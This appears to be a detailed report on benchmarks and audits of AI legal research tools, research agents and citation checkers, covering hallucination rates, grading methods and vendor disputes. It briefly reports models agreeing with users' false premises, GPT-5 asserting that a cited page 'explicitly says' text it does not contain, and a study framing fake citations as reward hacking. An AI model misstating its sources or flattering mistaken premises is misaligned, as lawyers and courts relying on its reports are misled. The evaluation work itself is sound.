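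Westlaw's answers failed more often than Lexis+ AI's partly because they were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Longer answers also take lawyers more time to check.

To test how much the results depended on the grader, a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. The new grade matched the original for 85.4% of them. Chance alone would have produced matches for a little over a third. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement is good for work of this kind.

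Hallucination rates were high for ordinary research questions and slightly higher for questions about a particular place or time. The tools did best on false-premise questions, but on these the graders also gave credit for a refusal if the tool said that it had found no relevant sources. This result therefore does not directly contradict Das and colleagues' finding that false premises remain difficult.

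The tools showed which documents they had fetched, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers and assign likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
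| The model misread or misreasoned from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came most often from the document search, and Westlaw's from writing the answer. A lawyer using the Westlaw tool would often have found the correct rule by opening the cited case. Opening the cited cases would help less when the search had missed the controlling case, because nothing on the screen would point to it. The researchers could not see which parts of each document the model had received, so these causes are informed guesses.

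### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Practical Law, a collection of guides and checklists that Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, writes for lawyers. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (LawSites, 2024) reported objections that the two tools were not comparable. Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, asked the Westlaw tool one of the audit's false-premise questions, why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. It correctly replied that she had not.

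Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. But in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, wrote that the company had offered access after seeing the paper in the days before publication. Magesh and colleagues date the access to after the release. Colbert's main argument was that the Practical Law tool should decline questions outside its own collection. This is a reasonable defence of the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but it does not explain the errors in the answers that the tool did give.

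The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool and found that its hallucination rate was almost twice that of Lexis+ AI. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded on Thomson Reuters' website that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought the researchers' test included kinds of questions that customers rarely ask.

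Both results could be right. Suppose a tool answers 95% of routine questions correctly but only 45% of hard ones. It scores 90% on a set with nine routine questions for every hard one, and 50% if the proportions are reversed. Thomson Reuters (2025) later sensibly advised buyers to test tools on the mix of questions their own lawyers ask. But the company did not publish its questions or answers, so outsiders could not check the 90%. Magesh and colleagues published their data, except for half of the questions, which they held back so that developers could not train on them. They also say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because those call for research, and because they wanted to test the vendors' promises.

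Whether those promises were accurate depended on what "hallucination" meant. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, had advertised that its product did not make up facts. Dahn had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and the full quotation shows that he meant made-up cases and statutes. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis defended the phrase "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by arguing that a link shows the source exists. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool which linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard. The promise may well have been accurate in its narrow sense, but a busy lawyer could easily have taken it to mean that the answers were reliable. LexisNexis promoted the first version of the audit in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, whose full headline compares the accuracy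 of Lexis+ AI with that of the Thomson Reuters product.

The audit's percentages no longer describe the products lawyers now buy. LexisNexis released a new version of its search system in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) points out that the tests also came before Lexis's Protégé, launched in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's new CoCounsel, launched in August 2025. The audit is still useful for its method and its catalogue of errors.

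### Lawyers against AI tools

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the next large test, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. The test compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. Several large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped write the questions. Vals AI ran the products in July 2025, sending each question once with no follow-up.

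Graders gave each answer a total score, with 50% for accuracy, 40% for authoritativeness (whether valid and relevant sources supported the answer) and 10% for appropriateness (whether a lawyer could pass it on to a client unchanged). According to LawSites, the legal products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* shows that the widely repeated figure of 69% for the lawyers is their total score. The AI products' totals were 74% to 78%.

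ChatGPT matched the legal products on accuracy but not on sources, where it scored 70% against their average of 76%. Vals AI attributes this gap to the products' access to legal databases. The gap is small, given that such access is a large part of what the products offer. The separate scores also don't show the share of answers that were both right and properly sourced, which is the figure a lawyer needs most. If the scores are shares of answers, 80% for accuracy and 76% for sources would put that figure anywhere from 56% to 76%. The scores can't be compared with the audit's "accurate" column to measure how much tools improved between 2024 and 2025.

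The lawyers came from one American firm and had experience in legal research. They got the same instructions as the products, could use any research tool without generative AI, and took about 23 minutes per question on average. Their results show that competent people working at that pace also make many mistakes. An AI tool with a 20% error rate is therefore not obviously worse than the ordinary first draft of a research answer, and it would be unfair to judge it against fault-free research.

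The result does not show that these products are better researchers than lawyers in general. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that the lawyers seem to have had no strong incentive to keep searching and no partner telling them to look again. Vals AI also did not test lawyers working with the tools, as they do at firms. The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, especially those that required distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting authorities, tasks common in litigation.

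The comparison also does not measure false citations in court. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that it left out questions about preparing material for court filings, where public chatbots had caused the big problems. A lawyer may lose as many points for missing a case as a model does for misdescribing one, even though the two errors have different consequences in court.

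Vals AI's legal research benchmark did not include the products that most American lawyers use. Legal IT Insider, in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, reported that some vendors had agreed to a legal research test as part of an earlier study, then stayed out when Vals AI made it a separate study. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit products built for large organisations. The smaller companies accepted a three-month gap between testing and publication, though vendors may have fair complaints about it. Vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, so the published scores probably come from products whose makers were content with how they did.

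### What vendors published in 2026

There still appears to be no independent test of the current Westlaw and Lexis research tools, and the available figures come from the companies. In July 2026, Thomson Reuters published results for Thomson, a model it had trained partly on Westlaw content. On 53 research questions written by the company's experts, Thomson with access to Westlaw and Practical Law gave more complete and better supported answers than leading general models with ordinary web search. Other language models scored the answers after being calibrated against expert grades.

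LawSites, in *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026), objected that this mostly compared Westlaw with the open web. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' technology chief, replied that the company had also given the other models access to its content. The four models in that comparison scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall, and Thomson's scored 0.89. At least one general model did better than Thomson's with the same sources, which suggests the documents matter more than a model's legal training. That fits the Vals finding on sources, but the company again made the measurement itself.

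Thomson Reuters has also built CoCoBench, a test of longer assignments. In one, the tool receives an antitrust complaint and must research the claims and possible defences and write a memo to the client. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports the company's results on 50 tasks estimated to take a lawyer six hours each on average. CoCounsel Legal finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys preferred its work to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Alexander, who is responsible for the product's reliability at Thomson Reuters, does not say how often the attorneys found the work worse than the reference, or unfit to use.

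The design of CoCoBench is better than the headline figure. It separates invented authorities from real ones that do not support the claim. It also separates sources that partly support a reasonable inference from sources that give no support because the right authority is elsewhere. Alexander calls misattribution potentially more dangerous than fabrication, a conclusion Magesh and colleagues also reached two years earlier. His article gives no rates for these categories. Publishing them, with the tasks and answers, would let outsiders judge how much the product has improved since the errors of 2024. The tasks also require the tool to plan its research and search repeatedly, so they test a research agent, as *Legal Research Bench* (2026) does.

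## Agents that carry out the research in many steps

A research agent can search repeatedly, whereas a tool that searches once has to answer from whatever that search returned. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next instruction, perhaps to open an opinion or save a passage for later, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of time.

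*Legal Research Bench*, which Vals AI published in October 2026, measures how well such agents work. Vals AI gave each model five tools. The first searches the web and returns links with short excerpts. The second searches CourtListener by keyword, ordinary question or citation, and fetches full opinions. The third fetches any other web page. The agent stores fetched documents under labels it chooses, and the fourth tool answers questions about them, so the agent can use very long opinions. The fifth submits the answer. None of them is a citator. Agents have three hours per question, but 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

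### One question from start to finish

One of the benchmark's public questions concerns a Virginia trucking company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought the trailers and leased them to the trucking company for $2,200 a month each. Four months later both compressors failed, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before repairing them. The trucking company has stopped paying. Is it allowed to stop, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

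The answer to both is no. Virginia has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings, and under its rules this is a "finance lease", in which the lessor only provides the money. Once the customer accepts the goods, it must keep paying even if they break, and its warranty claims are against the manufacturer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached this answer in 38 tool calls. It searched the web to identify the legal issue, read the Virginia statute and extracted the relevant passages, then ran a few targeted searches for cases. Its answer cites eight authorities: six sections of the Virginia Code, the official comment on the model statute, and *C & J Vantage Leasing Co. v. Wolfe*, a 2011 Iowa Supreme Court decision. The Iowa decision does not bind a Virginia court, and the answer presents it only as a sign that courts applying the same uniform text agree. All eight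 citations passed Vals AI's check, but the answer failed because it missed one of the 12 points the graders required.

Other agents failed for different reasons. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls, 117 of them web searches, and covered all 12 points but cited no authority. xAI's Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener, cited three authorities and earned 76% of the available points. Five models got full marks, each making 37 to 45 tool calls.

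### How the answers are graded

Fifteen practising attorneys, with 15 years of experience on average, wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented facts so that models could not recall the answer from training, and kept only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on. Where the law might change, the question gives a date. The questions cover eight areas of American law.

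For each question the attorneys also wrote a reference answer and a list of items that a correct answer must contain, each marked yes or no. The lists average 9.4 items, and the longest has 31. Each item is worth one to three points, and at least one three-point item covers the central legal conclusion.

Vals AI reports two scores. Partial credit is the share of available points an answer earns. The all-pass rate, its main measure, is the share of answers that meet every item and pass a source check. The whole answer fails if even one cited link is invalid or leads to something other than the named authority.

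Thirteen models produced more than 5,000 answers, so another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, graded them. To check its grading, Vals AI had three attorneys grade 341 items from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the items. It wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%, so it is slightly too strict.

Vals AI concludes that the model grades at least as reliably as the attorneys, because its agreement rate was 87.4% and theirs was 83.4%. But the 87.4% measures agreement with the majority of attorneys, while Vals AI's results describe the 83.4% as agreement between pairs of attorneys, which is harder to reach. With three graders, 83.4% agreement between pairs implies that the average attorney sided with the majority on about 92% of items, partly because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. On whether a whole answer passed, GPT-5.4 agreed with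 the majority 86.7% of the time, and the figure for the attorneys was 87.9%. The model therefore seems about as consistent as an attorney, but not clearly better.

### The results for thirteen models

All thirteen models came out between February and June 2026. Vals AI ran each one with the five tools, and again with no tools and a single attempt at an answer.

| Model | All-pass | Partial credit | All-pass without tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
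|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 29 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 67 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52 | $2.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% | 3.4% | 45 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% | 47 | $1.37 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 2.9% | 53 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 76.8% | 3.1% | 44 | $0.39 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 78.4% | 2.7% | 38 | $1.44 |
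| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% | 4.1% | 51 | $0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 22 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112 | $1.74 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% | 4.1% | 24 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94 | $1.90 |

Even the best model gave a complete and properly sourced answer less than half the time. Its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, and so could GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6.

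Without tools, the all-pass rate fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest without them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest drop, 34.1 points. The stronger models' advantage therefore comes mostly from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it.

Only 4.3% of runs met every item but failed the source check. In 29.5% of runs, the answer missed at least one three-point item, often the central conclusion. The remaining failed runs, about 39% of all runs, missed only items worth one or two points. Many of these items were also substantial, since they required a particular statute, rule or controlling case.

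Scores also varied by subject, with an average all-pass rate of 44.2% for health law and 14.9% for family law. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. The all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the others. These questions had slightly shorter grading lists than the rest, so longer lists do not explain the gap.

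The agents scored 28.7%, about average, on questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, although they had no citator. One possible reason is that these questions prompt the agents to look for later changes. A lawyer's ordinary question about a rule that a court has since overruled does not include that cue.

### Why high partial credit becomes a low all-pass rate

If an answer meets each of *n* items with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. The same calculation applies to false citations in a long brief.

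| Items required | 85% chance per item | 95% chance per item | 99% chance per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 77% | 95% |
| 9 | 23% | 63% | 91% |
| 20 | 4% | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the points. If its misses were independent, it would pass every item on a list of nine, the median length, about 24% of the time. This estimate is approximate because partial credit gives some items more weight. Its actual all-pass rate was 42.9%, which suggests that misses cluster, with some answers missing several items and others none. Across all the models, the all-pass rate fell from 41.8% for questions with six or fewer items to 15.2% for questions with thirteen or more.

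An agent would need to meet each item about 98.8% of the time to pass 90% of nine-item questions. An agent that improved from 85% to 95% on individual items would still leave more than a third of its answers incomplete.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Vals AI keeps testing new models on 208 of the questions, which it does not publish. On the *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard of 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 55.77%, or 116 correct answers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second at 55.29%, one correct answer behind. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the first thirteen models, scored 43.75% on the same questions, 12 points below Gemini 4 Carbon.

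The leaderboard shows what a general model can do with mostly free sources. It does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer, or products such as Westlaw's and Lexis's, whose agents can use a citator and a commercial database.

The top models differ far more in price than in score. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and took about five minutes, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 and took almost an hour for the same score. Family law is still the hardest area, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result there, with 10 of 22 questions. Questions that require reconciling several authorities are still the hardest type.

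### More searching and more citations

In the *Legal Research Bench* results, models that searched more did not do better. Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8, but its all-pass rate was about a third as high. GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored slightly lower. Which sources the agents searched may matter more. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged eight or nine web searches and about as many case law searches per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 86 web searches. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not rule out that a given model would benefit from a longer search.

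*LegalCiteTrust* comes closer to testing this, because its researchers gave one model more and more search tools. The benchmark has 72 tasks, each with a main question and several subtopics. Every citation gets a score from 0 to 1 for existence, for fidelity and for applicability. The three scores are multiplied, so a citation with 0.9 on each counts as 0.73, and a report's trust score is the average over its citations. A separate support score measures how much legal authority the report supplies, whether or not the report uses it correctly.

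The model was Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

| Search tools | Support | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Statutes | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Statutes and cases | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Statutes, cases and the web | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Case search raised the number of cases cited across the reports from 4 to 146, but the average citation became less reliable. A model that cites almost no cases has few chances to misdescribe one. The trust score is too generous to reports with few citations, since a report with none gets a perfect 1, so it is meaningful only alongside the support score.

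Checking the citations after the search helped more. When the researchers told the model which citations could not be found and had it revise the report, trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81. When they also gave feedback on fidelity and applicability, trust reached 0.89. Support fell from 0.49 to 0.42 because the model removed some of its authorities. The same three checks produced both the feedback and the final grade, which probably inflates the result. Even so, the gain from the fuller feedback suggests that a research agent should check how it uses each source as well as whether the source exists.

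### Harvey's tests on client files and court briefs

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, has built tests closer to the work its customers do. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each contains a folder of client documents and a short instruction like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. In one task, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent must find the contracts that a change of owner would affect, rate the risks and write a memo. The grading list has 57 items on nine problems hidden in the files.

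These tasks mainly test reading and drafting, because everything the agent needs is in the folder, but they also show how all-pass grading affects scores when lists average about 60 items. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 unpublished tasks, with internet access switched off. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on 19 November, meeting 96.3% of the items but completing only 27.08% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was less than two points behind on items, at 94.6%, but almost eleven points behind on tasks, at 16.25%. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5% of the tasks.

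Harvey's test of AI-written briefs on American case law is more relevant to court filings. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports the test's findings for Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. Harvey built the test from real federal cases, and in part of it the models could search CourtListener. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from their client's earlier filings, and relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

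A citation check would catch only the last of these errors. A needless concession can lose the client the case even if every authority in the brief is real, current and accurately described, and Hicks points out that noticing it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. The test shows that these errors happen, but she does not say how often each one occurred.

Harvey has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a search tool covering more than 9 million CourtListener opinions, and it has trained its own model on tasks with the same structure as its benchmark. Low scores for general models help it sell both. The way a test is built can also lower the scores. Snorkel AI, which supplied data for an earlier Harvey research benchmark, says its role was to find case law problems that the leading models could not yet solve. Scores on such a test are weak evidence of how models handle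 ordinary research questions. Still, the errors in the briefs are plausible, and they are awkward for any company that sells AI drafting, including Harvey.

### Whether all-pass grading is too strict for a draft

Vals AI argues for all-pass grading on the *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard because a partly correct answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point, which can make it more dangerous than a wrong one. Grupen and colleagues make the same argument using a takeover as an example, where a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the sale. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which covers a separate run of Harvey's tasks, also uses the all-pass rate as its main measure.

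These arguments are strongest when nobody adds the missing part. A lawyer who receives a draft with eight of nine points right may need only a few minutes to fix the ninth, and would reasonably call the draft useful. How long the fix takes depends on what is wrong or missing. The lawyer can correct a wrong deadline by opening the cited rule, but to notice an omitted exception, they must know the field or repeat much of the research.

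A measure between the two would count answers that get all the most important points right. In the October results, about 70% of runs met every three-point item, while 27% met every item. The 70% figure is a fairer estimate of how often an agent provides a good starting point, but it also means that a reviewing lawyer should expect a serious gap or error in about three drafts out of ten.

All-pass grading also depends heavily on the quality of the list. Vals AI reports that 17 items in Harvey's 120 unpublished tasks were impossible to satisfy and that Harvey later removed them. Each item had made its task impossible to pass, however good the work was, but would have barely changed a partial-credit score.

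In another respect, the measure may be too lenient. The lists contain what an answer must include, so an answer could meet every item and still add a false statement that no item covers. Long answers leave more room for such statements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per question in *Legal Research Bench*, more than four times the length of the attorneys' reference answers. Thomson Reuters (2026), presenting its own benchmark, CoCoBench, raises the related objection that a score based only on yes-or-no items can hide failures an experienced attorney would notice in the finished work. The company competes with Harvey, but the objection is sound.

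Law firms mostly want to know which tasks they can hand over. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) says Harvey's benchmark is meant to sort tasks into those that an agent can do subject to a lawyer's review and those that people should largely keep. A lawyer using an agent with an all-pass rate of 56% still has to review every answer, because nothing marks which ones are complete. *Legal Research Bench* proposes that future tests also measure whether agents signal uncertainty, ask for clarification or refer a question to a person. An agent that reliably marked its doubtful answers would be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that did not.

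It is also unclear how lawyers would score under the same rule. Their overall score of 69% in Vals AI's 2025 comparison included partial credit, and *Legal Research Bench* gives no scores for lawyers. None of these tests measures how long a lawyer takes to bring an agent's draft up to standard, compared with doing the research from scratch.

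## Software that checks citations in a draft

Citation-checking software works on a finished draft, whether a lawyer or a model wrote it. A full check has six steps, and most steps need more data than the one before.

| Step | Data needed | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract every citation | The draft and a list of reporter abbreviations | Plain software, for standard formats |
| 2. Look up each reference | An index of volumes, reporters and first pages | Plain lookup, if the index is complete |
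| 3. Compare the case name with the reference | The case names in that index | Plain lookup, with some tolerance for abbreviations |
| 4. Check the quotation and the pincite | The full opinion with its page numbers | A text search for quotations; a reader or a model for paraphrases |
| 5. Judge whether the passage supports the claim | The cited passage and often the rest of the opinion | A lawyer, or a model that will sometimes be wrong |
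| 6. Check later treatment | Later decisions that cite the case | A citator |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that looking up citations can expose fabricated ones. Finding wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented authorities requires a person or a program to read the opinion.

Asking a model to check citations without a database is a poor substitute even for looking them up in one. *LegalCiteBench* gave models paragraphs of legal analysis, some with a wrong volume, page or reporter, and asked them to find and correct the errors from memory. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 45, GPT-5-mini about 55, and SaulLM-54B, a model trained for law, 76.

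### Extracting and looking up citations

Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offers a free tool for the first two steps. Lissner (2024) announced it as a guardrail against invented citations. The database held nearly ten million citations at the time and now holds 18,119,492, according to the tool's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

A program called Eyecite does the extraction. Free Law Project developed it with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab after analysing more than 50 million citations from over two centuries. Eyecite finds each combination of volume, reporter and page and tidies the format, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". The tool then searches the database and returns one of five results:

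- **found**, with the record of the case;
- **not found**, when the format is valid but nothing in the database matches;
- **invalid**, when no such reporter exists, as in "33 Umbrella 422";
- **ambiguous**, when several decisions match ("1 H. 150" fits one case in Handy's Ohio Reports and another in the Hawaii Reports);
- **too many**, for every citation after the 250th in a single request.

The tool accepts at most 64,000 characters per request, about 50 pages, and looks up about 60 citations a minute. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it would take several requests and more than 15 minutes. A program that sent only the first part would leave most of that brief unchecked. Hicks explains that the version on CourtListener's website checks one citation at a time, and if someone pastes in a longer passage, it looks up only the first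 citation it finds.

The tool doesn't look up statutes, law journals, or the short forms "id." and "supra", which lawyers use to refer to a source they have already cited. This step would miss a misquotation attached to an "id."

"Found" means only that some decision has that reference, so a program must also compare the case names to catch an error like the false grand jury citation. The comparison must allow for different forms of the same name. One brief cites *FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County*, which CourtListener lists under "Fraternal Order of Police", and a program that required an exact match would report this correct citation as a mismatch.

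### Real cases that a lookup cannot find

"Not found" is the hardest result to interpret, because it covers both invented cases and real ones missing from the database. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, were not on CourtListener. Most of the missing ones were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The briefs predate ChatGPT, so nearly all of these citations are presumably real. A checker that treated every missing citation as fabricated would wrongly flag about ten citations in a brief with 100 real ones.

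Citation-checking software also makes errors outside law. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish sources that don't exist from sources missing from its databases. The researchers had to recheck 31,980 unconfirmed citations using a model with web search.

Free databases also have incomplete copies of some cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Judges' words are in the public domain, but the standard page numbers come from commercial publishers' printed volumes, and free copies often lack them. Without page numbers, software can confirm that a quotation is in the opinion but not that it is on the cited page.

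Canada has a more complete free database, CanLII, so a failed search there is better evidence that a case doesn't exist. But when Liu and colleagues wrote, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a checking program could not use it.

### Agents that check citations

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 passages published in June 2026, to test software on the first five steps. They took 1,000 excerpts from the older appellate briefs and put errors into half of them. They created wrong pincites by substituting an earlier page of the same opinion, and misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. The other 300 passages are statements of a case's main holding that models wrote for the 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

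Models were tested on 390 of the passages, each working as an agent with up to 30 steps per passage. The agent could look up citations, open and search opinions on CourtListener and search the web, and it kept a running list of the citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. Recall is the share of real errors that the agent flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors.

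| | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 40.8% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| **Recall, all errors** | 84.4% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 50.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 48.9% | 60.3% |

The tools considerably improved GPT-5's recall, which was 58.2% without them, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. It had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%), so a lawyer could trust its flags more but would have to worry more about what it missed.

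The perfect scores for non-existent citations are less impressive than they look. To ensure these citations were false, the researchers used reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which a lookup can reject as invalid. A model that invents a case usually places it in a real reporter, and the lookup then returns "not found", just as it does for a real case that the database lacks. The figures for misrepresented content may also be too high. More than half of those errors seem to come from the 300 model-written holdings, and 86% of these were wrong, so a checker that tends to flag everything would do well on them.

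Wrong pincites were the hardest errors for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch, partly because the agents often had no page numbers. In one run, GPT-5 had to check a citation to *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09. Looking up page 608 failed because the index lists cases by their first page. GPT-5 then correctly guessed that the case began on page 599 and found the opinion, which contained both quoted phrases but no page markers. It later found web pages that quote the passages with page numbers, but used all 30 steps without settling whether the pincite was right. It correctly did not flag the citation.

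The 390 passages contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better agents searched further before deciding. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cites the same case and number, and accepted the citation. Claude Code often searched CourtListener for the case itself instead of its Westlaw number. This avoids false alarms, but a real case with the wrong Westlaw number could pass.

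GPT-5 missed some errors because it ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues examined the non-existent citations, mismatched names and misquotations it missed, and in 36.7% of these cases the agent had reached the 30-step limit before reaching a conclusion about the citation. It often repeated a search that had already failed. The median passage had only two citations, so a full brief would take much more work to check, and the test does not show how accurate the agent would be over hundreds of citations.

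The agents also found mistakes that people had made. GPT-5's flags led the researchers to more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, including "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659" and a quotation with "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all". The researchers had assumed the original briefs were free of errors, so they had to correct their answer key. A checker like this would be useful even in an office that never uses AI for drafting.

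### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

Models can miss bad citations even when they have the cited text. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and the paragraph that cites it, and asked whether the citation was on point. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either swapped in another case or changed only the page number. The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but 74–93% when the substitute was another case cited nearby in the same opinion. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

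The models tended to accept a page on the right subject even if it did not support the claim. In one example, a court quotes a securities case, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino*, for the rule that a reader must judge statements in context. The rule is on page 364, but Verma changed the reference to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" a sentence about context that does not appear there. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses came with an explanation of this sort, which would mislead a lawyer who read only the explanation.

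A plain text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. Software that checks quotations word for word and uses a model only for paraphrases should do better than a model alone, though it would need to allow for brackets, omitted words and passages that continue onto the next page.

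Verma tried stricter instructions, which told the model to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on topic. Every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more correct citations. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, but flagged 36% of correct citations, up from 12%. Claude Opus 4.6's catch rate rose by 15 percentage points and it flagged only one point more of the correct citations, but it still caught only about half of the wrong pages. Some of the models' misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page sometimes does support the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

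Models do much better when the question is whether a whole opinion supports a claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) presents PARCEL, a test built from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. It contains 3,396 short claims modeled on the explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter describe something it doesn't contain. The model reads the full decision and chooses among these three labels.

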